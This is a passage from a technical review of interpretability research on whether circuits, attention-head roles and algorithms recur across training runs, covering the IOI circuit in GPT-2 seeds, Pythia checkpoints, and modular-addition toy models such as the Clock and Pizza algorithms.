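A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the altered sentence. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) rank the edges with EAP-IG and look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. A stricter threshold would usually give a larger circuit, so the circuits found in any two runs depend on this choice.

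### Heads, roles and algorithms

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) pass this information to the last position. Name-mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the S-inhibition heads' signal is mostly about position, for example "don't attend to the second name".

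Researchers can compare two runs by their heads and edges, by the roles of the heads, or by the algorithm that the roles carry out. The results can be completely different. Here is an invented, simplified circuit with one head for each role. The numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero:

| Role | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| S-inhibition | 7.4 | 8.0 |
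| Name-mover | 9.2 | 10.7 |

Each circuit has three edges. In run A they are 3.1 → 7.4, 7.4 → 9.2 and 9.2 → output. In run B they are 3.5 → 8.0, 8.0 → 10.7 and 10.7 → output. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. The circuits share none of their six edges, so their similarity is 0. If we replace each head's number with its role, both circuits become duplicate-token → S-inhibition → name-mover → output, and the similarity is 1.

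Overlap by head number is nearly meaningless across training runs, because head numbers are arbitrary. It is informative only within one trained model, where 7.4 is the same head each time researchers extract the circuit.

The similarity also depends on whether two heads in one run can match the same head in the other. If run B has a second name-mover head, which also reads from 8.0 and writes to the output, the similarity by role is still 1 because both name movers can match the one in run A. But if each head can match only one other, run A's three edges match only three of run B's five, and the similarity falls to 0.6.

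Comparing algorithms is even less strict. A run that detects the repeated name with induction heads alone would lack one of the roles in the table, but it would still follow the same algorithm if we describe the algorithm as finding the repeated name and predicting the other one.

### How much circuits vary within one model

Repeating circuit extraction on the same trained model can give different circuits, much as SAEs trained on it with different seeds find different latents. Comparisons of circuits between training runs therefore need to use this variation within a single model as a baseline.

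The word "seed" causes confusion here because in circuit papers it often refers to the extraction, not to training. None of the seeds in the following four papers produces a new training run. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the seed selects the contrasting texts used to find circuits in Gemma 2 2B. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a circuit-discovery toolkit, appears to use seeds 42 to 44 for repeated extractions from existing models. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports five "execution seeds", all on one frozen copy of Pythia-410M. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports stability across 40 seeds, but these control random deletion masks in a study of image data.

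Other studies change the prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from a dataset tailored to each model with circuits from a smaller dataset that all the models share. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from different variants of the same task. These are the similarities within one trained model:

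| Study | What changed | Parts compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CircuitKIT* | Extraction seed | Nodes | 0.80–0.92 |
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | Dataset | Edges | Above 0.83 in three of four models |
| *CircuitSteer* | Contrasting texts | Edges | 0.77 and 0.58 for two behaviours |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Variant of the task | Top 5% of edges | 0.30–0.66 |

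All of these values are far above chance for small circuits. Two random selections that each contain a fraction f of the edges have a Jaccard similarity of about f/(2 − f), which is 0.03 when f is 5%. But the values are also well below 1, so if two training runs had a similarity of 0.6 after researchers paired their heads, the runs might differ no more than two circuits extracted from the same model do.

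The extraction method can matter even more. On the IOI task, *CircuitKIT* found that a method called CD-T gave circuits as faithful as those from EAP and its variants. The EAP methods recovered the heads of the published circuit, but the CD-T circuit contained none of them. A researcher who used one method on run A and the other on run B could conclude that the runs had nothing in common, even if they were identical.

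High faithfulness is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a separate test across six model families, every circuit the toolkit extracted with EAP-IG did better than a random circuit of the same size, but in the closest case where the ratio could be calculated, the extracted circuit did only 1.2 times as well as the random one.

There may be no single correct circuit. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some toy models and found several structurally different circuits that all met the usual criteria. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and a second paper from Méloux's group, which found that gradient-based edge scores vary greatly between inputs. According to *Certified Circuits*, the second paper also found that EAP-IG circuits can vary substantially between repeated extractions, even on the same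 dataset. The ablation method can also change the circuit, since replacing an activation with zero, with an average or with its value on another text can have different effects.

Because of redundancy, a pruning program can return different circuits for the same mechanism. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one. The program can safely remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. A small change in the prompts can change which edge it keeps.

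Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They used ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, added a control set sampled by frequency, and extracted three circuits per condition in each model, 75 in total. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges that appeared for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that ACDC samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

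The test can detect real differences between circuits. Six small transformers were trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuits extracted for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

Circuits found on different variants of a task are not always interchangeable. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on one variant of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a faithfulness of 39% on another variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit. The two circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.46. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a moderate overlap whether two circuits are interchangeable, and have to test each circuit on the other's prompts.

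That test is harder to apply between training runs, because a list of edges from run A doesn't show which edges correspond to them in run B. Researchers could instead find the heads with the same roles in run B, corrupt everything else, and check whether run B still performs the task.

### Indirect object identification in five GPT-2 runs

Few published studies repeat a circuit analysis on models trained with different seeds. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so for IOI, using the five Stanford runs of GPT-2 small and OpenAI's original model.

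For each sentence, they made a donor sentence that repeated the other name. They then replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the original sentence's last token with the outputs of the same heads at the donor's last token. The intervention succeeds if the model switches to the donor's answer. A set is sufficient if the intervention succeeds in more than a threshold share of cases, such as 90%.

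To avoid the noise of a search, He and colleagues selected the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They also tested every single head and all 10,296 pairs among the model's 144 heads. The table gives the highest success rates:

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
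| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |
| OpenAI | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

In each of the five Stanford runs, exactly one pair of heads is sufficient at 90%. In nine of the ten comparisons between these runs, the two runs have no head number in common. Seeds 81 and 777 both use head 8.7, but this is probably a coincidence. If each run's head in layer 8 had a random number from 0 to 11, there would be a 62% chance that at least two of the five matched.

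The layers agree much better. Every pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, although fewer than 3% of all possible pairs fit that description. This is good evidence that relative depth recurs, but the true chance level is higher than 3% because only heads that act at the last position can pass the test, and they have to come after the heads that detect the repeated name. Since those earlier heads can't pass the test, the experiment can't show whether they recur.

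He and colleagues give the heads' roles only for the OpenAI model, where all three are S-inhibition heads from the published circuit. In the Stanford runs, the head in layer 8 could be an S-inhibition head and the later one a name mover. Testing what each of the ten heads attends to and copies could settle this. The difference between the OpenAI and Stanford models may not come from the seed, since the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently in each layer.

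The number of heads needed depends on the threshold. All five runs need two heads at 90%, and only seeds 49 and 343 need a third at 95%. With two heads, those two runs pass the 90% threshold by less than one percentage point. A success rate near 90% on 2,048 pairs has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so another sample of sentences might put either run below the threshold. In simulated tests with an error rate of at most 5%, He and colleagues needed a median of 528 interventions to establish that two heads are enough for seed 21, but 72,728 for seed 343.

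The difference between runs at the 95% threshold is also no larger than the changes within one run. He and colleagues followed seed 21 through training and measured the success rate of the best pair among its final 14 heads. From 200,000 to 400,000 steps, task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The best pair's success rate began at 95.8%, fell to about 94%, and ended at 96.3%, so the run needed two heads to reach 95%, then three, then two again.

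### Six runs of a retrieval task

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model with six different seeds. The model has eight layers of 16 attention heads. It was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with occasional recall passages mixed in. For example, a passage might start with "The secret code is" and a code word, continue with filler text, and then ask for the code. The model learned to answer in all six runs, but Xu reports that each run used different heads.

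Head numbers are arbitrary, so the more relevant result is that one procedure identified the important heads in every run without task labels.

The procedure measures how much a head's output varies with the text. Xu collects the head's outputs at the question for many texts and calculates their participation ratio, which is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction. This ratio is the effective rank that Gerasimov and colleagues calculated for SAE latents, but with squared singular values. Xu adds up the ratio's excess over 1 during training, so heads that keep responding to the content of the text score highest.

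In the run with seed 42, four heads in the first layer stood out at about step 800, when the model was learning the task. They attended to the code word much more than to other positions. Ablating them in the trained model reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four other heads in the same layer had no effect. The control makes this convincing evidence that the four heads matter in that run. But a high participation ratio doesn't identify a head's role, so finding high-scoring heads in all six runs doesn't show that the runs use the same algorithm.

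Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of different sizes. This figure compares different models rather than seeds and counts specialised heads without matching them, so it doesn't measure how much of a model recurs across seeds. A related count in three models with about one billion active parameters ranged from 4.7% to 27.3%, and Xu limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale.

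### What training time and model size add

Tigges and colleagues studied circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They extracted circuits at many points in training but used only one training run of each size, so their results show how circuits vary with training time and model size but not across seeds.

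Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, head 5.9, lost this function late in training as head 11.0 took it on more strongly. The model's performance remained stable.

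To check whether the IOI algorithm also remained stable, Tigges and colleagues classified the heads again at each checkpoint and measured how much of each step those heads accounted for. They used path patching, which changes what one group of heads sends to another and measures the effect on the answer. Suppose that corrupting everything the name movers receive from earlier heads lowers the correct name's lead by 3 points, and corrupting only what the S-inhibition heads send them lowers it by 2. The S-inhibition heads then account for 67% of that step.

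The share of the effect that came from heads in known roles was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. These shares did not shift dramatically after the circuit formed in any model from 160M to 2.8B. This is fairly strong evidence that the broad algorithm persists when individual heads change. The evidence is weaker for the first step, where a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count. A share of 50% also leaves half of the effect to heads outside the known roles.

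The models also differed. The 160M model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of names that appeared earlier, helped the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name, but similar heads in the original GPT-2 circuit hurt performance. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. But the smallest sufficient set doesn't always grow with model size. When He and colleagues tested recall of capital cities in the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three.

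If heads can exchange roles within one run without changing the algorithm, runs with different seeds plausibly also assign the same roles to different heads. Testing this would require repeating Tigges and colleagues' role measurements on several seeds of one model. The comparison would also need a baseline from within a run, because the nodes in a circuit can change significantly even near the end of training, as Tigges and colleagues found for the pronoun task. A difference between two seeds would be meaningful only if their circuits were less alike than those from late checkpoints of the same run.

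## Whole algorithms in small models trained on exact tasks

Apparent internal differences between two language models may come from the autoencoder, the circuit search or the matching rule instead of the models. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by training tiny networks on tasks with exact answers, such as adding whole numbers. Each network learns only one task, so researchers can often work out its whole algorithm from the weights and confirm it by ablation. They can then compare the algorithms from different runs without relying on a similarity score.

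### One family of algorithms for groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set, and that can always be undone. One example is the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Another is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

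The algorithm they found uses group representations. In this mathematical sense, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

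If c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Every group has a limited number of basic representations, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any combination of them and add up their scores.

For addition modulo 113, each of these representations turns numbers into rotations. With frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation by 2πka/113, and the score of answer c is proportional to

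cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same scores, so there are 56 different frequencies to choose from. One of Chughtai and colleagues' transformers learned frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another, which differed only in its seed, learned 11, 12 and 18. Suppose the inputs are 50 and 80. Their sum is 130, so the right answer is 17. If all frequencies have equal weight, the total scores for three possible answers are:

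| Answer | Frequencies 16, 30, 56 | Frequencies 11, 12, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 18 | −0.47 | 2.14 |
| 25 | 2.36 | 0.61 |

Both runs output 17 by rotating and comparing, but 18 is a close competitor in one run and 25 in the other. The two runs have no frequencies in common, even though they use the same algorithm, so measured overlap depends on which of the two is compared.

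Part of this difference is only a matter of labels. Doubling every number modulo 113 before training makes the task no harder or easier, because sums still work, with 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and the network starts with random vectors for the numbers. But a solution that had frequency 16 under the old numbering has frequency 8 under the new one. Renumbering in this way can turn any single frequency into any other, so the choice of one frequency is as arbitrary as a head's number within its layer. However, no such renumbering turns the whole set {16, 30, 56} into {11, 12, 18}, so these two runs differ by more than their labels.

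Networks trained on this task shared individual frequencies no more often than chance would predict. Four transformers learned three or four frequencies each, and the six pairs among them had one shared frequency in total. If each run had picked its frequencies at random, we would expect about 1.3. Four networks without attention learned 10 to 15 frequencies each, and their six pairs had 14 shared frequencies in total, compared with about 16 expected from random choice.

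Chughtai and colleagues count a representation as learned if its predicted scores correlate with the network's scores at more than 0.005. This threshold is very low, so some of the 10 to 15 frequencies may contribute little.

### Which representations the runs prefer

The group of reorderings of five objects has representations of different sizes, and relabelling can't make those equivalent. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network without attention on this group 50 times. Most runs learned two representations, usually the "sign" (a single number, 1 or −1) and the "standard" one (4-by-4 matrices). Three others appeared less often, and the one with 6-by-6 matrices never appeared.

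The representations a network learns therefore vary randomly with the seed, but some are much more likely than others. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, and they found a trend in that direction, with exceptions. Networks often learned 5-by-5 representations when 4-by-4 ones were enough. They also learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size, although the other would have performed better for the same total weight size. They consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not always learn the others in order of size.

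The strongest evidence for the algorithm itself comes from one network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail. Of its 128 neurons, 7 worked only on the sign representation, 119 worked only on the standard one, and 2 were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that carries ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

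They then checked 56 more networks, covering seven groups, two architectures and four seeds, and concluded that all of them use this algorithm. The fit was looser in some cases, and in one run on the same group of reorderings, the algorithm explained only 39% of the variance in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the remainder to the neurons, which can only approximate multiplication and so produce unwanted terms. The ablation supports that explanation for the main network, but the 61% left unexplained in this run could more easily include something else.

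They distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that all the models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They consider their results compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. They still see promise in a periodic table of features, provided that different networks may use different selections from it. Analysing only one of these networks would reveal the method that the others use, but not their frequencies.

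### The Clock and the Pizza

Even the algorithm a network learns can vary. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two main methods, both of which start by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles, just as we count around a clock face to find that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other.

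The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 both give 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies toward 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8 o'clock, so both midpoints fall on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like pairs of pizza slices. Doubling the angle of the midpoint gives the answer, because twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 o'clock.

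The network can double an angle without multiplying. Write the midpoint as L(cos t, sin t), where t is its angle and L its distance from the centre. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and

|L cos t| − |L sin t| ≈ L cos 2t

because |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than about 0.17. A similar formula gives L sin 2t. The circuits in trained networks are more complicated than this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's output for every input, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how. That paper sets out to explain how, and describes the computation as numerical integration.

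With w = 2πk/p for addition modulo p, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint, at the centre, so one circle can't separate them. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with the three main circles and 100% with three weaker ones added, while a Clock network reached 100% with three circles.

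### Telling the two apart

Gradient symmetry, one of the two tests Zhong and colleagues use, measures whether a small change to the first input's vector affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the second input's vector. The effects must be the same in the Pizza algorithm, because only the average of the two vectors matters. They generally differ in the Clock algorithm, because the effect of one input depends on the other. In the paper's example networks, the average cosine similarity of the two gradients was 99.4% for Pizza and 33.4% for Clock.

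The other test, distance irrelevance, measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It divides the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by their spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, and Zhong and colleagues use roughly 0.4 as the dividing line.

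A simple measure of fit would have separated the algorithms less clearly. For one isolated circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula also explained 75%. Someone who had only the Clock formula and accepted any fit above 70% would have concluded that this network used the Clock algorithm.

The balance between attention and the other layers largely determines which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues mixed each attention pattern with a constant one in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with mostly normal attention tended to learn the Clock. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a higher proportion of normal attention to learn the Clock. Attention provides a way to multiply, while ReLU layers easily compute absolute values. Zhong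 and colleagues drew a new attention setting for each run, so their results show how architecture affects the algorithm, but not how often the algorithm changes when only the seed does. Some networks may also be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met Zhong and colleagues' standard for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these algorithms for later. But the standard is strict, requiring the four main directions of the embeddings to match single cosine waves with a score of at least 99.5%. A network that uses only circles could fail the test if it has two of equal size, because its main directions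 can then mix both frequencies. Some of the apparent variety may therefore come from the test.

### Whether they are really two algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the ordinary theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8, because each remainder leaves several evenly spaced candidates and only 8 fits both.

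A prime such as 59 has no divisors that would give exact lists, but placing the numbers on a circle gives approximate ones. At frequency 15, adding 4 to a number moves it 60/59 of a turn, almost back to where it started. A neuron that responds strongly to a number *a* therefore also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. The paper finds this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks. Each group of neurons with a shared frequency favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and adding the groups together singles out one answer. The Clock network's contributions to the scores look much the same.

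The earlier distinction still holds, because the two kinds of network use different operations to combine their inputs, and their scores depend differently on a − b. Both narrow down the answer with several frequencies, so they share an algorithm unless its description includes how each frequency combines the inputs.

### Several induction circuits in one model

In Wang, Baker and colleagues' two-layer models, an induction circuit could occupy the layers in only one way. With three layers and one head in each, there are three possible circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, without MLP layers, to study how the starting weights determine which circuit forms. The model's input is four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and the correct output is the second token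 of that pair.

Each circuit needs a previous-token head, an induction head in a later layer, and output weights that read the result. Musat and colleagues expressed the functions of these parts as seven directions in weight space, and restricted training to those directions by projecting the weights back onto them after every step. The strength of each direction was then a single number that they could set at the start and track through training. They drew the starting values of two of these numbers, the matching strengths β and β″, at random between 0 and 0.6, and started everything else at zero. They trained several thousand models this way and identified the winning circuit in each by ablating all but one circuit at a time and checking which one gave the lowest loss.

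Their phase diagram places every run at its starting values of β and β″ and colours it by the winning circuit:

| Layers of the circuit | Its own matching strength | Starting values that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | β | Large β and large β″ |
| 1 and 3 | β′ (starts at zero) | Larger β |
| 2 and 3 | β″ | Large β″ |

The circuit with the strongest start doesn't seem to win every time. If it did, β would help only the circuit in layers 1 and 2, and β″ only the one in layers 2 and 3. But a larger β also seems to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use it, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a large β″, which is part of the competing circuit in layers 2 and 3.

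Musat and colleagues attribute this to how the circuits share heads. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 use the same previous-token head, so training one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers for different jobs. A large β″ may strengthen that circuit enough to suppress the one in layers 1 and 3, which lets the circuit in layers 1 and 2 dominate. This account fits the boundaries in the diagram, which are gradual between the two cooperating circuits and sharp around the circuit in layers 2 and 3, where a tiny change in the starting values can change which circuit dominates. Some runs near the gradual boundary may use a mixture, but the colouring would not show this because it assigns each run a single circuit.

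All three circuits work by matching and copying, so the same function would recur in every successful run, though the layers that perform it would vary. We can't tell from the diagram how often ordinary training would produce each circuit, because the share of runs of each colour depends on the chosen range of 0 to 0.6, and an ordinary model starts with random values in every direction, not just two.

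Musat and colleagues also examined two five-layer models trained, with fewer restrictions, on a task that requires two lookups in a row. The first used layers 1, 3 and 4, and the second used layers 1, 2 and 3. In the first model, the four standard parts of the circuit gave an accuracy of 59%, and adding three smaller "aiding" parts raised it to 92%. The second model had only one aiding part, which raised accuracy from 72% to 84%. Comparing only the standard parts would make the two models look more alike than they are.

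### Matching outputs without matching component effects

McCann studied a transformer with 104,448 parameters that processes strings of three kinds of brackets. At each position, it outputs the current token, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string has been valid so far. The model has two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. McCann trained one reference run, then four more with different seeds, all using the reference run's trained input and output weights and keeping them fixed, so these runs should be more alike than fully independent ones.

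McCann set limits for agreement before the analysis. The KL divergence between the runs' outputs had to be below 0.0001. The effects of ablating each component, replacing its output with its average, had to have a correlation above 0.99 between runs. These are the results for each run compared with the reference:

| Run | KL divergence of outputs | Correlation of component effects |
|---|---|---|
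| 1 | 0.000053 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.000190 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.000026 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.000024 | 0.52 |

Three of the four pairs passed the output test, but none came near the limit for component effects. The run with the closest outputs had the lowest correlation.

Models with identical outputs can respond differently when a component is ablated, because the training loss depends only on the components' combined output. Suppose one run computes bracket depth with a single head, and another uses two heads that each supply half of the same signal. The intact models produce the same outputs, but ablating one of these heads removes the signal in the first model and only halves it in the second.

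The correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten components, eight heads and two MLP layers. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.16 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.52, and about 0.11 to 0.92 for 0.69. Both intervals exclude 0.99, but neither shows how different the mechanisms are. The assumptions are also doubtful, since the effects of ablating heads in the reference run ranged from 0 to 23, and a few large values can determine the correlation. If one run depends on a single component, another depends equally on that component and one more, and the other eight have no effect in either run, the correlation is 0.67. A difference in one component out of ten could therefore produce a value like McCann's.

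The pairing of components may also be wrong. Head numbering is arbitrary here too, so McCann first searched for the reordering and rotation that made the weights of the two runs most similar. The best alignment still left a weight difference at least 260 times the preset limit. Two of the reference run's heads had large weights but almost no effect on the loss, and McCann notes that such heads account for much of the remaining difference. They could have caused the search to pair the wrong heads, which would lower the correlation even between runs with the same mechanism. With four heads in each of two layers, there are only 576 ways to pair heads within layers. Computing the correlation for all 576, or pairing heads by their roles, would show how much of the mismatch is due to wrong pairing.

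McCann's correlations above 0.999 within a single run don't provide a baseline, as McCann acknowledges, because the predicted effects there equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity. Comparing ablation effects on two separate sets of strings, or at two late checkpoints, would give a more useful baseline.

### Whether the findings apply to language models

The best reason to expect similar results in language models is that some of the same patterns have already appeared there. Indirect object identification used different heads in each GPT-2 run but at similar depths, and Pythia's heads changed roles during training while the broad algorithm stayed the same, both of which weak universality would predict. In toy models, such variation occurs even when the task is exact and researchers can read the mechanism, so it doesn't require messy data or an imperfect tool. Musat and colleagues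 mention that several phenomena, including the dependence of in-context learning on the training data, first appeared in synthetic tasks and later in more general settings.

However, the toy tasks may exaggerate how arbitrary features are. The 56 frequencies in modular addition are equivalent and a network needs only a few, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Features of language are much less interchangeable. A model that has to predict both commas and years, for example, benefits from representing both in every run. The group of reorderings is closer to language because its representations differ in size, and some were clearly learned more often than others across the 50 runs. A language model also has to learn far more features than one set of frequencies, and two runs that each learn most of the useful ones must overlap.

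Training runs could also learn more varied algorithms for language than for arithmetic. Many language tasks have no exact solution, so runs might combine different rules of thumb that work about equally well. If two known algorithms and several unexplained ones can solve addition modulo 59, a harder task could have many more.

Chughtai and colleagues' networks were also trained differently from language models. They were trained on a small table of examples thousands of times and memorised it long before they learned the general rule, while Pythia is trained on its text roughly once. Musat and colleagues left out MLP layers and restricted the weights, and whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on an attention setting that no normal language model has. Chughtai and colleagues say they did not test whether their results extend to larger models with practical tasks, and Zhong and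 colleagues write that applying their methods to such models would take significant additional work. The toy studies are therefore better evidence about what can vary between runs than about how much of a language model does vary.

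## How the criterion changes the count, and what to report

Published results on recurrence range from about 1% of neurons to a circuit that appears in every run. It makes no sense to average these figures, or to conclude from them that circuits recur more than neurons, because the studies counted different things by different rules. These are the main results:

| Part and study | What the seed changed | Score | Pairing rule | Baseline | Threshold | Result |
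|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | Language model | Correlation of activations | Best match in any layer | Random mixtures of neurons | Excess above 0.5, averaged over four runs | 1.23% |
| Neurons, GPT-2 small (Gurnee and colleagues) | Language model | Correlation of activations | Best match in any layer | Random mixtures of neurons | Excess above 0.5, averaged over four runs | 4.16% |
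| Neurons, GPT-2 small at 300,000 steps (Nandan and colleagues) | Language model | Correlation of activations | Best match in any layer | Random mixtures of neurons | Excess above 0.5 in each pair of runs | 5.71% |
| Attention heads, 8-layer model (Bali and colleagues) | Language model | Cosine of attention patterns | Best match in the same layer | None | None | Layer averages of 0.70 to 1.0 |
| SAE latents, Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | SAE only | Cosine of encoder and decoder vectors | One-to-one | None | 0.7 for both vectors | 42% |
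| SAE latents, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | SAE only | Cosine of decoder vectors | Nearest neighbour | Untrained GPT-2 | 0.7 | About 75% |
| SAE latents, Pythia-160M (Wang, Ge and colleagues) | Language model and SAE | Correlation of activations | Best match in any layer | Random SAEs | None | Average of 0.725 |
| Latents of one SAE, Pythia-70M (McCann) | Language model | Correlation of activations after a fitted rotation | Each latent with itself | Same test without the rotation | 0.5 | 15–51% |
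| Induction heads, two-layer model (Wang, Baker and colleagues) | Language model | Functional definition | None needed | None | At least one head | Four of four runs |

The three neuron results are the easiest to compare, although the studies combined the runs differently and used different amounts of text. The 42% and 75% figures both estimate the share of latents with a match in one other SAE, but the 42% comes from a stricter matching rule. Neither figure is comparable to the neuron results, because the SAEs were trained on the same language model.

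The head stabilities and the 0.725 are average similarities, not percentages of recurring parts. McCann's 15–51% is a share of latents, but each latent had only one possible partner. The result for induction heads is a share of runs, and it would still be 100% even if these heads made up only a tiny part of each model.

### Individual units or the space they span

Suppose that run A represents four independent features, f₁ to f₄, with equal variance and one unit for each. Run B also has four units, but they mix the features:

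b₁ = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/2

b₂ = (f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄)/2

b₃ = (f₁ + f₂ − f₃ − f₄)/2

b₄ = (f₁ − f₂ − f₃ + f₄)/2

The signs form a 4×4 Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. Each unit in run B has the same variance as a single feature, because it is the sum of four independent terms that each contribute a quarter of that variance. Its covariance with any one feature is plus or minus half that variance. Every correlation between the two runs is therefore 0.5 or −0.5, and no unit matches at a threshold of 0.7.

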